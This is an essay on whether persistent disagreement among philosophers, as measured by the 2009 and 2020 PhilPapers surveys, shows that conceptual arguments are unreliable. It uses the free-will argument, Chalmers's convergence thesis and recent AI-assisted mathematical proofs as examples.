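# Disagreement among philosophers as evidence about the reliability of conceptual arguments

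## Conceptual arguments, soundness and reliability

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether there is a god, whether anyone has free will and how the mind relates to the body. They still disagree, and surveys of the profession now measure how much. Some philosophers treat this disagreement as evidence about philosophy itself. If able people read the same books, reason carefully and reach incompatible answers, then perhaps their way of reasoning does not often lead to the truth. Brennan (2010), in *Scepticism about philosophy*, drew that conclusion outright, and others resist it. The dispute also matters outside philosophy, because people reason in the same way about other subjects where answers cannot yet be checked, such as the behaviour of very advanced artificial intelligence.

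### What makes an argument conceptual

In philosophy, an argument consists of premises and a conclusion they are meant to support. A conceptual argument is one whose key premises rest on reflection, definitions or imagined cases rather than observation. Philosophers also call it an a priori argument or, pejoratively, an armchair argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* explains the idea with pairs of sentences. Anyone who understands the word "vixen" can see that all vixens are female, but finding out whether all vixens are cunning requires observing them. Similarly, a person can conclude that it is wrong to punish the innocent by thinking about punishment, but has to learn from experience that people whom a court has punished unjustly often become angry.

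Chalmers argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) that philosophy differs from mathematics and experimental science in its starting points. Mathematicians also work without observation, but their proofs start from axioms they already accept. Experimental sciences start from observations. A philosophical argument for anything surprising almost always needs a further premise, which an opponent can reject without much difficulty. Someone who doubts that a drug lowers blood pressure can run another trial, but no trial or axiom settles whether free action requires the ability to do otherwise.

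Many arguments combine conceptual and empirical premises. Proof establishes that two and two make four, but only measurement shows that two quarts of water and two quarts of carbon tetrachloride do not make four quarts of liquid. An argument counts as conceptual here if it depends mainly on armchair premises, even if others come from physics or psychology.

Reflection can also lead people to accept claims that are false or that conflict with one another. Kant thought that every event has a cause and that one can know this a priori, but many physicists now believe that some subatomic events are random. Another example is a cone-shaped pile of a thousand beans. It is surely a heap, and taking one bean from a heap surely leaves a heap. Both premises seem true on reflection, but applying the second repeatedly implies that a single bean is a heap, and then that no beans at all are a heap, so at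 least one premise must be false.

### One argument, taken apart

Determinism is the thesis that the remote past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards, down to the last detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a short argument that determinism would rule out free will. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. A person who acts of her own free will could have done otherwise.
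2. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody acts of her own free will.

People who accept the conclusion are incompatibilists, and people who think we could have free will even if determinism is true are compatibilists. Line 3 is a conditional, so accepting the argument leaves open whether determinism is true, which is a question for physics.

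The argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true as well. Validity depends on an argument's form, not on whether its premises are believable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with false premises: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. A small change would make the free will argument invalid. If premise 1 instead read "a person who could have done otherwise acts of her own free will", line 3 would no longer follow, because determinism would rule out only one way of acting freely, and there might be others.

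A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion is also true. People want arguments to be sound, but soundness is much harder to check than validity.

The logician Kurt Gödel's ontological argument illustrates how much harder it is to establish soundness than validity. His 1970 manuscript derives the necessary existence of a God-like being from its possibility. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) used a proof-checking program to work through a large collection of results about the argument, and listed the axioms that each theorem's proof uses. He also recounts that a computer-supported study in 2016 found Gödel's own axioms inconsistent. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the original argument was valid but could not have been sound. A variant by Dana Scott still proves that the God-like being necessarily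 exists, but it also has the unwelcome consequence of "modal collapse", meaning that whatever is true is necessarily true. A reader who dislikes either result can accept all of the computer's output and still reject an axiom, and the program cannot settle whether she is right to do so.

In the free will debate, too, philosophers disagree about the premises. Early compatibilists disputed premise 2. They took "she could have done otherwise" to mean "she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to", which can be true in a deterministic world. Cases like the following refuted that reading. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who does not know this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted the blond puppy, she would have picked it up, so the compatibilists' reading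 implies that she could have picked it up, when plainly she could not.

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a case meant to refute a principle about moral responsibility, and compatibilists have since used it against premise 1, which is about free will. In the case, Jones decides to shoot Smith. Unknown to Jones, a man named Black is ready to manipulate him into shooting if he wavers. Jones doesn't waver, so he shoots Smith without any interference from Black. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems to have acted freely and to deserve the blame. Philosophers still argue about whether the case works. Nobody in this debate gathered data, and it is hard to see what data they could have used.

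If Frankfurt's followers are right, premise 1 is false and the argument is unsound. It does not follow that free will is compatible with determinism, because incompatibilists have other arguments. One is that a person acts freely only if she is the ultimate source of her action, and that in a deterministic world nobody is the ultimate source of anything she does. The story of Jones and Black does not obviously undermine this argument. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion. When John Paul II was pope, this argument had one: all popes live in the Vatican; John Paul II lives in the Vatican; therefore John Paul II is a pope. It was still unsound, because the same reasoning would imply that members of the Swiss Guard who live in the Vatican are popes.

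Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the point into probabilities. Write X for the claim in question and A for the statement that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The first term covers the case where the argument works, and the second the case where it fails and X may be true or false for other reasons. For a valid argument whose conclusion is X, P(X | A) is 1. Suppose a reader gives the free-will argument a 40% chance of being sound, and thinks incompatibilism has a 30% chance of being right if the argument is unsound. She should then put incompatibilism at 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 58%. If a colleague convinces her that premise 1 is false, she should go down to about 30%, not to zero. The 30% is roughly her background probability, the probability she would give the claim if she set this argument aside.

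Ord and his colleagues were considering calculations that reassure us a catastrophe is very unlikely. For example, a report might put the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it is, then the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

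### Beliefs, arguments and methods

People who say that philosophy is "usually wrong" may mean philosophers' beliefs, their arguments, or the methods that produce both. These three can have very different error rates.

In a hypothetical department of ten philosophers, seven believe the answer to some question is yes and three believe it is no. The true answer is yes, so 30% of the beliefs are false. The philosophers have published five valid arguments, four for yes and one for no. The argument for no must be unsound, since its conclusion is false. Three of the arguments for yes are also unsound, because each contains a false premise and reaches the right answer by luck. So 80% of the arguments are unsound. Four of the seven who believe yes grew up believing it, and no argument ever affected their belief. The other six philosophers were undecided until they studied the arguments. Three of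 them then concluded yes and three concluded no, so studying the arguments led to the wrong answer half the time.

So the same ten people yield rates of 30%, 80% and 50%, and someone who quoted the first as the share of bad arguments would be badly wrong. Counting people also differs from counting arguments, because an unsound argument counts once whether it has persuaded one person or a thousand. One fixed relation between the rates is that a valid argument with a false conclusion is always unsound, so among valid arguments the share that are unsound is at least as high as the share with false conclusions, and can be much higher.

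Disagreement is interesting as evidence because in real philosophy nobody can look up the right answers. Even in the example, we can count some of the errors without knowing the true answer. Whichever answer is right, at least three of the ten philosophers are wrong, including exactly three of the six who studied the arguments, since those six split evenly.

Here, a method is reliable if it gives true answers more often than false ones on the questions people use it for. Brennan's *Scepticism About Philosophy* sets the same threshold, requiring only that a reliable method be more likely than not to give its user true beliefs. Philosophers who base a theory of justified belief on reliability usually require more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the proportion of true beliefs should presumably be well above one half.

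Even the low standard of reliability can be hard to meet when a question has many possible answers. Brennan imagines a student who faces ten rival theories of consciousness. If exactly one is true, a blind guess has a one in ten chance of finding it. A method that found it four times in ten would be much better than guessing but still unreliable. A method can therefore be unreliable in this sense without being worthless, and much of the dispute over philosophy's record is about which of these critics have shown.

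Epistemologists call deduction conditionally reliable because its conclusions are true whenever its premises are. If philosophers are often wrong, the cause is more likely to be the source of their premises than their deductions, although published arguments sometimes contain invalid steps too.

### Which cases to count

In the imaginary department, six people used a method on one question, which is too little evidence to judge the method. Judging it requires its record over many questions, and that record depends on which questions are included. A base rate is how often something is true in a whole class of cases, before considering the details of any particular case. That class is called the reference class.

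The free-will argument belongs to many classes. It is a philosophical argument, an argument about free will, an argument that specialists have scrutinized for decades, and an argument against a view rather than for one. The last class might matter, since Chalmers thinks philosophers are much better at ruling out specific views than at establishing positive answers to their biggest questions. Each class could have a different share of sound arguments, and nothing in the argument itself determines which class is the right one. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty arises in some form for all the main interpretations of probability, including frequentism.

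The same problem arises for methods. Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house. His method could be described as perception, vision, or the visual recognition of maples in good light, and each of these has its own success rate. Epistemologists call this the generality problem and have not agreed on a solution. The blog post *unreliable philosophy* (2012), a reply to Brennan, asks whether "philosophy" in general is the right class. It may be wrong to judge a person who reasons well about probability by the record of everyone who has ever written about God.

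With advanced AI, the choice of reference class is harder still, because the subject is new and critics have not had centuries to test the arguments. These are recognisably the same sort of argument, and some are alarming while others are reassuring. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines an argument that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a reassuring argument in numbered steps. The argument is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only if human frailty plays a part, that people can reduce that frailty and have other reasons to do so, and that there is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. The paper notes that the step from these premises to the conclusion about spending is open to debate.

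*Why They Disagree* (2025) similarly classes as factual a premise in the investor Marc Andreessen's case against fears of extinction. The premise is that people with these fears contradict themselves, because they imagine a machine able to destroy the world and yet so limited that blind rule-following would derail it. But testing this premise means asking whether great ability and blind obedience to a rule can go together, which takes the same kind of armchair reasoning as Jones and Black.

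If able people apply the same methods to free will and reach incompatible answers, how reliable are those methods, and how far can someone trust them on a subject like advanced AI, where she cannot yet check the result? If most arguments of this type were unsound, the argument for expecting extinction and the arguments for calm would both lose support. This would not make either conclusion false, but anyone who had relied on one of these arguments would have to return to her background probability and find other grounds for it.

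## What surveys of philosophers show

Before 2009, claims about what most philosophers believe were based largely on impressions. In November 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, surveyed philosophers about their views. They conducted a larger survey in the autumn of 2020.

### How the two surveys worked

*What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) reports the results of a 2009 survey sent to all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, most of them in the United States and Britain. The survey was completed by 931 people (47%). Each of the 30 questions offered two to four short labels as answers. For the question about the mind, the labels were "physicalism" and "non-physicalism". Respondents could accept a label, lean toward it, or choose another reply, for instance that they accepted both views,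 were undecided, found the question too unclear to answer, or did not know the issue well enough.

Bourget and Chalmers raised the number of questions to 100 for the second survey, reported in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. They invited 7,685 philosophers, made up of permanent faculty in six mainly English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Everyone received the same 40 main questions and at least ten of the 60 additional ones, which were often more specialised. About half went on to answer all 100.

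The headline percentages combine respondents who accept a view with those who only lean toward it, and the mix varies considerably between questions. In 2009, 73% chose atheism, and 62% of all respondents accepted it outright. On free will, 59% chose compatibilism, but only 35% accepted it and 24% leaned toward it.

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey let respondents endorse more than one answer to a question. The inclusive count for an answer covers everyone who endorsed it, while the exclusive count covers only those who endorsed no other answer. Virtue ethics, for example, had 37% on the inclusive count and 25% on the exclusive one.

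### The answers in 2020

The table gives inclusive percentages for ten of the main questions, so a row can add up to more than 100. The percentages leave out people who skipped a question or did not know the issue.

| Question | What it asks | Answers (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | Is there a world outside our minds, and can we know about it? | Realism (yes to both) 79.5; idealism (reality is mental) 6.6; scepticism (we cannot know) 5.4 | 9.8 |
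| A priori knowledge | Can anyone know things without relying on observation? | Yes 72.8; no 18.5 | 8.7 |
| God | Is there a god? | Atheism 66.9; theism 18.9 | 14.0 |
| Trolley problem | Should one divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one? | Divert 63.4; don't 13.3 | 23.4 |
| Meta-ethics | Are there objective moral facts? | Moral realism (yes) 62.1; anti-realism 26.1 | 11.8 |
| Free will | Do we have it, and could we have it if determinism were true? | Compatibilism 59.2; libertarianism (we are free, and determinism is false) 18.8; no free will 11.2 | 11.4 |
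| Mind | Is the mind wholly physical? | Physicalism (yes) 51.9; non-physicalism 32.1 | 15.9 |
| Abstract objects | Do things like numbers exist? | Nominalism (no) 41.9; Platonism (yes) 38.4 | 19.7 |
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box or two? | Two 39.0; one 31.2 | 30.2 |
| Normative ethics | What is most basic in ethics? | Virtue ethics (character) 37.0; deontology (duties) 32.1; consequentialism (results) 30.6 | 18.2 |

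In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Players who take only the closed box nearly always get the million. But the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, so taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more in either case.

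Two of the 40 main questions, on philosophy's aims and methods, invited several answers. On 22 of the other 38, more than half of respondents favoured one answer. An answer got more than 70% on only four questions, and none got 80%. Most of these questions therefore have a favourite answer with many opponents. The usual picture of an evenly divided profession fits only some of them, such as those on abstract objects and Newcomb's problem.

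The short argument that determinism would rule out free will is valid, so the 59% of respondents who accept or lean toward compatibilism must reject, or lean toward rejecting, one of the argument's premises. Many of the other 41% work in the same departments and know the same objections.

### How philosophers rate their own field

Few philosophers think poorly of their subject's record, despite how much they disagree. When surveyed in 2020, 42% said there is a lot of philosophical progress, 47% said a little and 4% said none. More of them, 56%, said there is a lot of philosophical knowledge, while 33% said a little and 4% said none. Specialists in metaphilosophy, the study of philosophy's aims and methods, were more likely to say there is no philosophical knowledge (12%, against under 4% of other philosophers), but most of them also said there is a lot.

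Most respondents also value conceptual analysis, which means working out what falls under a concept and why. When they picked the most useful or important methods, 71% included it and 60% included empirical philosophy.

These answers need not conflict with the splits in the table. A philosopher can think her colleagues know a lot about which arguments fail, or about what follows from what, and still expect them to disagree about God. She may also think her own side knows the answer. Nobody asked respondents what that knowledge was, so the 56% is weak evidence that the field has answered its central questions.

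### What changed between 2009 and 2020

To compare the two surveys, Bourget and Chalmers used the exclusive count and looked only at departments like those in the 2009 survey. They measured each view's "swing", the change in its relative strength from 2009 to 2020. A view's relative strength is its share minus the average share of all the views offered on that question.

For example, in 2009, 51.6% of respondents chose classical logic, the standard system, and 15.4% chose non-classical logic, which gives up some of its rules. The average of those shares is 33.5%, so non-classical logic's relative strength, its share minus the average, was −18.1. In 2020 the shares were 39.8% and 17.0%, and its relative strength was −11.4. This was a swing of 6.7 points toward non-classical logic, although its own share rose by only 1.6 points. Most of the movement was from classical logic to "other", which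 in this comparison includes people who endorsed both systems. The 2020 format made endorsing both easier, which may explain some of the swing.

The largest swing was 7.5 points, away from invariantism, the view that the standards for counting as knowing something do not vary with the conversation. The tenth largest was 3.1 points. Some of the big swings went toward the view that was already ahead, as with compatibilism and a priori knowledge, and others went toward a minority view. The leading answer changed on two questions. Narrow pluralities now think that aesthetic value is subjective and that a person can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at all motivated to avoid it.

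Among philosophers who answered both surveys, most swings were under 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.9, toward not diverting the trolley. Bourget and Chalmers take this to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. The support is limited because a swing is a net figure. If ten physicalists had given up physicalism and ten of their opponents had adopted it, the swing would be zero.

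Part of the change in the departments came from new members. The share of philosophers accepting a priori knowledge grew in the departments, with a swing of 4.3 points, while those who answered twice moved slightly the other way. Views that gained more in departments than among individuals were often popular with younger philosophers. Agreement can therefore rise without any argument persuading anyone who held the opposite view.

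The two PhilPapers surveys, eleven years apart, are a short record, and PhilPapers lists the 2020 survey as its most recent. Later studies are narrower. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) draws on a 2024 study in which Henne and colleagues asked 151 philosophers of science and 384 physicists to rate their agreement with statements about science and reality. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a three-year study, with 16 participants, of how philosophers judge AI's philosophical abilities.

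### Philosophers misjudge how divided they are

Alongside the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran a "metasurvey", in which philosophers predicted how the faculty members in the target group would answer. The 216 respondents from that group greatly underestimated how many colleagues would choose "other", so Bourget and Chalmers set that category aside and rescaled the remaining answers to add up to 100%. The average error was still 14.8 percentage points. On a question with two answers, an error of 15 points could mean, for example, predicting an even split when the real one is 65 to 35.

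On 19 of the 30 questions, the predictors identified the leading view, or expected a near tie, but underestimated how far ahead it was. For example, the analytic–synthetic distinction separates sentences that are true by meaning alone, such as "all vixens are female", from sentences whose truth also depends on how the world is. On average the predictors expected half of their colleagues to accept it, and 71% did. They expected 67% to be scientific realists, who think that successful theories describe the world more or less as it is, and 87% were. On four questions they got the leading view wrong. The worst case was aesthetic value, which they expected 68% to call subjective, but only 46% did.

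Philosophers tend to overestimate how divided their profession is. Wishful thinking does not explain this, because survey respondents slightly underestimated support for their own views. The literature may mislead them, since philosophers who disagree with the majority have much more reason to publish a paper about it than those who agree. Arguments from disagreement should therefore use survey results rather than philosophers' impressions of the field.

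These errors can also affect which arguments philosophers write. Bourget and Chalmers imagine an author who accepts the analytic–synthetic distinction and thinks it would strengthen her paper, but leaves it out because she wrongly believes that most of her colleagues reject it.

### Specialists and everyone else

If philosophical training leads people toward the truth, one might expect specialists on a question to agree with one another more than their colleagues do. In 2009, specialists and non-specialists differed by an average of 9.3 percentage points per answer when Bourget and Chalmers excluded "other" responses. In 2020, with "other" again excluded, specialists agreed more than non-specialists on some questions and less on others.

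| Answer | Specialists (%) | Non-specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Theism (philosophy of religion) | 78 | 17 |
| Aesthetic value is objective (aesthetics) | 75 | 53 |
| One box in Newcomb's problem (decision theory) | 23 | 46 |
| Physicalism about the mind (philosophy of mind) | 67 | 61 |
| Classical logic (logic) | 54 | 73 |
| Standards for knowledge vary with context (epistemology) | 50 | 71 |

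Decision theorists and aestheticians agree among themselves more than other philosophers do. Logicians and epistemologists are more divided, on questions where people outside those fields clearly favour one answer. Philosophers of mind hardly differ from the rest.

The result for theism is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Studying the arguments for God may convince people, or religious people may be more likely to take up the philosophy of religion. The second explanation is plausible, but the surveys cannot distinguish between the two because they did not record what respondents believed before choosing a specialism. The same uncertainty applies to every row of the table.

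A majority among specialists may settle little for someone who already has a firm opinion, as an example from decision theory shows. The forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks down the answers by field. Of the 48 decision theorists who gave a view on Newcomb's problem, 73% would take both boxes and 21% would take one. The post nevertheless calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" because people who take one box end up with more money, and it ranks the other fields by how far they avoid the same mistake. Most decision theorists know that argument well and are not persuaded by it. Anyone who defers to them is trusting that their training makes them better judges of the problem, which counting their answers cannot establish.

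In 2009, specialists were also more likely than non-specialists to reject the options offered, for example by accepting both or by calling the question too unclear. They did so 15.4% of the time, compared with 12.2% for non-specialists. On "empiricism or rationalism", 39% of specialists rejected the options.

Temperament may also explain some of the differences. According to Daily Nous' *What Predicts Professional Philosophers’ Views?* (2021), Yaden and Anderson gave 314 respondents, 264 of them professors, questions from the PhilPapers survey and measures of personality, well-being and life experience. They found little or no evidence that personality or demographic background predicts philosophical views, but a few other psychological traits did predict them.

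### How far to trust the figures

More than three quarters of the philosophers invited in 2020 did not complete the survey. Among those who did, people who work mainly in metaphysics, epistemology and neighbouring fields were over-represented by about half, and women were under-represented by about a quarter. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers by gender and specialism to match all the philosophers invited. No answer to a main question changed by as much as four points, though the share seeing "a lot" of progress fell from 41.5% to 38.3%. Answers to a few of the additional questions changed more, and the share who think true contradictions are impossible fell by nearly ten points.

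Reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, and one of these, a dislike of multiple-choice philosophy, probably matters. Bourget and Chalmers, in *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers Survey*, mention numerous emails from people who had not taken the 2009 survey and thought the whole idea silly or unphilosophical. Philosophers who feel this way are likely to dislike the answer choices too, so the share of all philosophers who would answer "other" is probably higher than the published share.

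An essay in the magazine The Point develops this complaint. Its author argues that the format treats philosophy as a list of set questions with two or three answers each, whereas in much of the best work, philosophers challenge the questions themselves. One example is Cora Diamond's paper on eating animals. Diamond is plainly troubled by the practice, but her main claim is that people who make the familiar arguments against it misunderstand what is at stake, so a survey answer in favor of vegetarianism would not capture her view. Respondents could say that a question was too unclear to answer, but in 2009 only 6% did so for the question about the mind and 3% for the one about free will. This suggests that few people willing to take the survey think those two debates are confused, though the figures don't cover those who declined to take it.

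The "other" column mixes different kinds of reply. In 2009, 47% of respondents fell into it on Newcomb's problem, but half of those said they did not know the problem well enough and more than a quarter were undecided, so most of them were not defending a third answer. In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers left replies of insufficient familiarity out of the main results, which is why only about 1,070 of the 1,785 respondents appear under Newcomb's problem.

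Short labels also make answers harder to interpret. "Rationalism" sometimes means the view that there is a priori knowledge, yet in the 2020 survey, 73% of respondents accepted a priori knowledge and only 34% accepted rationalism. The survey's designers concede that philosophers have no agreed meaning for the term. When two people read a label differently, their answers can give a false appearance of agreement or disagreement.

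Question order also affected some answers. In a companion to the trolley problem, the choice is whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five people. Among those who took a side, 89% would divert the trolley when the two questions came in one order, and 78% when they came in the other. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no reliable effect, so this case looks unusual.

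Both surveys lean heavily toward analytic philosophy, the tradition dominant in English-speaking universities. In 2020, 1,430 respondents identified with it and 113 with the continental tradition, and more than half of all respondents worked in the United States. Bourget and Chalmers included no questions from non-Western traditions because they found none that enough respondents would know. The lean partly reflects the profession they sampled. In Daily Nous' *Underrepresentation of Non-Native English Speakers in Philosophy* (2026), Marsili and Rehren present a study of more than 100,000 papers and conclude that analytic philosophy under-represents people whose first language is not English. The figures therefore describe disagreement among people with similar training, and including more philosophers from other traditions would probably increase it.

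The choice of questions also favors disagreement. Bourget and Chalmers looked for well-known questions with a standard set of rival answers, so questions that philosophers had already settled had little chance of selection. A survey of physicists can have the same bias. For the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), *Physics Magazine* collected 1,675 responses on black holes, quantum gravity and other open problems. However the respondents divided, their answers would not show how much of physics is settled.

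Because of this objection, the surveys can't show what share of all philosophical questions remain open. The objection is weaker against using them to estimate how often careful argument leads people to agree on questions that are still in dispute. That requires a sample of disputed questions, which is roughly what the surveys provide. Free will, God and the mind are on the surveys' list because they are central to the subject, and philosophers had been arguing about them for centuries before the list was made. The designers also included one question they expected to be nearly settled, about the external world, because they were curious whether anyone still held positions that philosophers often treat as dead. In 2020, 12% of respondents chose idealism or scepticism on that question.

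## Whether philosophy converges on answers, and why it may not

The 2009 and 2020 surveys are too close together to show whether philosophers are slowly approaching agreement. Disagreement in other fields has often been temporary. Geologists once argued bitterly about whether continents move, and within a few decades nearly all of them accepted that they do. If philosophical disagreements usually ended the same way, the splits in the surveys would show only that philosophers have unfinished work. But Chalmers argues that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions of philosophy, meaning the ones philosophers consider central at a given time.

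### Chalmers's argument

Convergence is a rise over time in the share of a field that gives the same answer to a question. Chalmers measures it on the questions that were big at the start of a period. Today's big questions would be an unfair test, because people count a question as big partly because they disagree about it. By "large" he means as large as in the hard sciences over the same period, and he includes mathematics among them. His argument has two premises:

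1. The empirical premise: philosophers have converged less on answers to their big questions than hard scientists have on answers to theirs.
2. The bridging premise: if so, philosophers have also converged less on the true answers.

The bridging premise could be false, even though it sounds like a truism. Suppose that over a century the share of biologists who gave a certain false answer rose by 60 percentage points, while the share of philosophers who gave a certain true answer rose by 10. Philosophers would then have converged less than biologists but made more progress toward the truth. Chalmers replies that scientists' agreement is at least as likely as philosophers' to be agreement on the truth. A critic might object that most past scientific theories turned out to be false, but Chalmers answers that the questions can be coarse, with a few options that cover all the possibilities. For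 example, "Do continents move?" has a true answer even if every detailed theory of how they move is wrong.

Testing the empirical premise properly would take a PhilPapers survey from 1809 and another from 1909, with matching surveys of physicists, chemists and biologists. Nobody ran them. It would also take a measure of agreement, and one that Chalmers suggests is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

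Here D_o is how often two people disagree, and D_e is how often they would disagree by chance. On a question with two answers, two people who answered by coin toss would disagree half the time, so D_e is 0.5. If a field splits 60 to 40, two members picked at random disagree 48% of the time, and alpha is 0.04. If it splits 90 to 10, they disagree 18% of the time, and alpha is 0.64. The split between compatibilists and everyone else is about 60 to 40, which is barely any agreement by this measure.

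Chalmers claims only that philosophers have converged on a smaller proportion of their big questions than scientists have. He accepts that some philosophical questions, perhaps including whether all people are equal, have dropped off the list of big questions because philosophers came to agree about them. He also accepts that some big scientific questions, such as how life began, remain open.

### Hilbert's list and Russell's

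Lacking those surveys, Chalmers compares two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 unsolved problems. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians have clearly solved about ten, with universal agreement, and partly solved seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, which covers questions such as whether matter exists and what justifies us in expecting the future to resemble the past. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems, and have come close on almost none.

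Comparing Hilbert's problems with Russell's is a little unfair to philosophy, because Hilbert was setting targets for research and tried to make most of his problems as definite as he could, while Russell was introducing beginners to old puzzles. Even so, two of Hilbert's problems were so vague that mathematicians doubt any result could count as a solution.

Hilbert's first problem asks whether there is a set larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute that such a set exists. Mathematicians disagree about whether this result solves the problem, and some have looked for new axioms that would decide it. So when shared axioms don't settle a question, mathematicians disagree much as philosophers do. This suggests that their usual agreement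 owes more to shared starting points than to any special gift for reasoning.

Artificial intelligence widened the gap between the two fields in 2026. Hilbert's eighth problem includes the Riemann hypothesis, a precise claim about where a certain function equals zero, with consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains that Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, instead of an ordinary paper.

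A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs accepted the proof. One of the checks listed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that the main theorems depend on only three axioms, all standard in Lean.

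The proof leaves other parts of the eighth problem open, including the twin prime conjecture, so the number of Hilbert's problems that are completely solved has not gone up. But it was not an isolated success. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), AI had proved a weaker relative of the hypothesis by October, and human experts had worked through that proof. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes to that point had been on problems posed by Paul Erdős.

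Garud (2026) reports in *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben* that the Riemann proof would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out for human readers, and that even Alpöge does not yet fully understand it. The people who checked it nevertheless agreed within about a day that it was correct. Philosophers have argued for generations about the short argument that determinism rules out free will, although it is plainly valid. Length and difficulty can't explain their disagreement, which is about the argument's premises, and no program can check those.

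### What the optimists say

In *Thinking about Progress*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton find a common pattern in arguments for pessimism about philosophical progress. The pessimist names something that progress requires, usually agreement, and then argues that philosophy has too little of it. Some optimists reply that there is more agreement than it seems, and others that progress does not require agreement.

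Daniel Stoljar argues that the problem Descartes raised about mind and body is different from the one philosophers now discuss under the same name. On his account, philosophers have solved Descartes's problem and largely agree on the solution, but they seem to have been stuck on one problem for nearly four centuries because its successor has the same name.

Dellsén and colleagues also describe Stoljar's treatment of a problem about meaning that he takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. It consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

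- There are facts about what words mean.
- If there are such facts, people's behaviour fixes all of them.
- If there are such facts, people's behaviour does not fix all of them.

Most philosophers now reject the second claim, and Stoljar counts this as solving the problem. He thinks philosophers have solved other big problems in the same way, by rejecting a claim that all facts of one kind are really facts of another kind.

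Cases like this show that careful argument can lead a divided field to agree. But rejecting the second claim establishes only that something besides behaviour helps fix what words mean, and leaves open what that is. Chalmers doesn't count merely ruling out a view as answering a big question. The appeal to successor problems also makes it harder to justify trusting today's arguments. If philosophers solved the old mind–body problem and now face a harder one, their success with the old one is only indirect evidence about how they will do with the new one.

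Bryan Frances points out that philosophers spend little time on what they agree on, since they have little reason to debate it. This fits the finding that philosophers overestimate how divided their profession is. But it can't explain away the disagreement in the survey results, because respondents reported their own views. Timothy Williamson holds that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964, and much more in 1964 than in 1924. Chalmers agrees, but thinks most of this knowledge concerns smaller matters, such as which views conflict and where particular arguments fail. He also concedes some movement on the big questions, especially toward atheism. If that movement is toward the truth, he guesses, the share of philosophers with true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 may have been 10 to 20% higher in 2009 than in 1809.

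Herman Cappelen denies that progress requires agreement. If several people search a haystack for a gold coin and one of them finds it, they can say that they have found it. Likewise, he argues, if one philosopher comes to know the answer to a question, philosophers collectively know it. But suppose a hundred people search, one finds the coin, and the other ninety-nine each bring back a brass button that they mistake for gold. The group has found the coin, but a bystander who trusted a searcher chosen at random would almost certainly get a button. So Cappelen could be right about progress even if philosophers' methods are unreliable.

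Keren, in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, argues that if philosophy has a primary goal, it is to understand philosophical problems, and that philosophers can do this without agreeing on the answers. Someone can know an answer without understanding it, for instance by taking an expert's word for it. Anyone can now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, though perhaps nobody fully understands why. By contrast, specialists on free will understand very well how the competing views fit together, but they can't agree on which is true. Keren's account may well describe what philosophers do best, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe an argument's conclusion.

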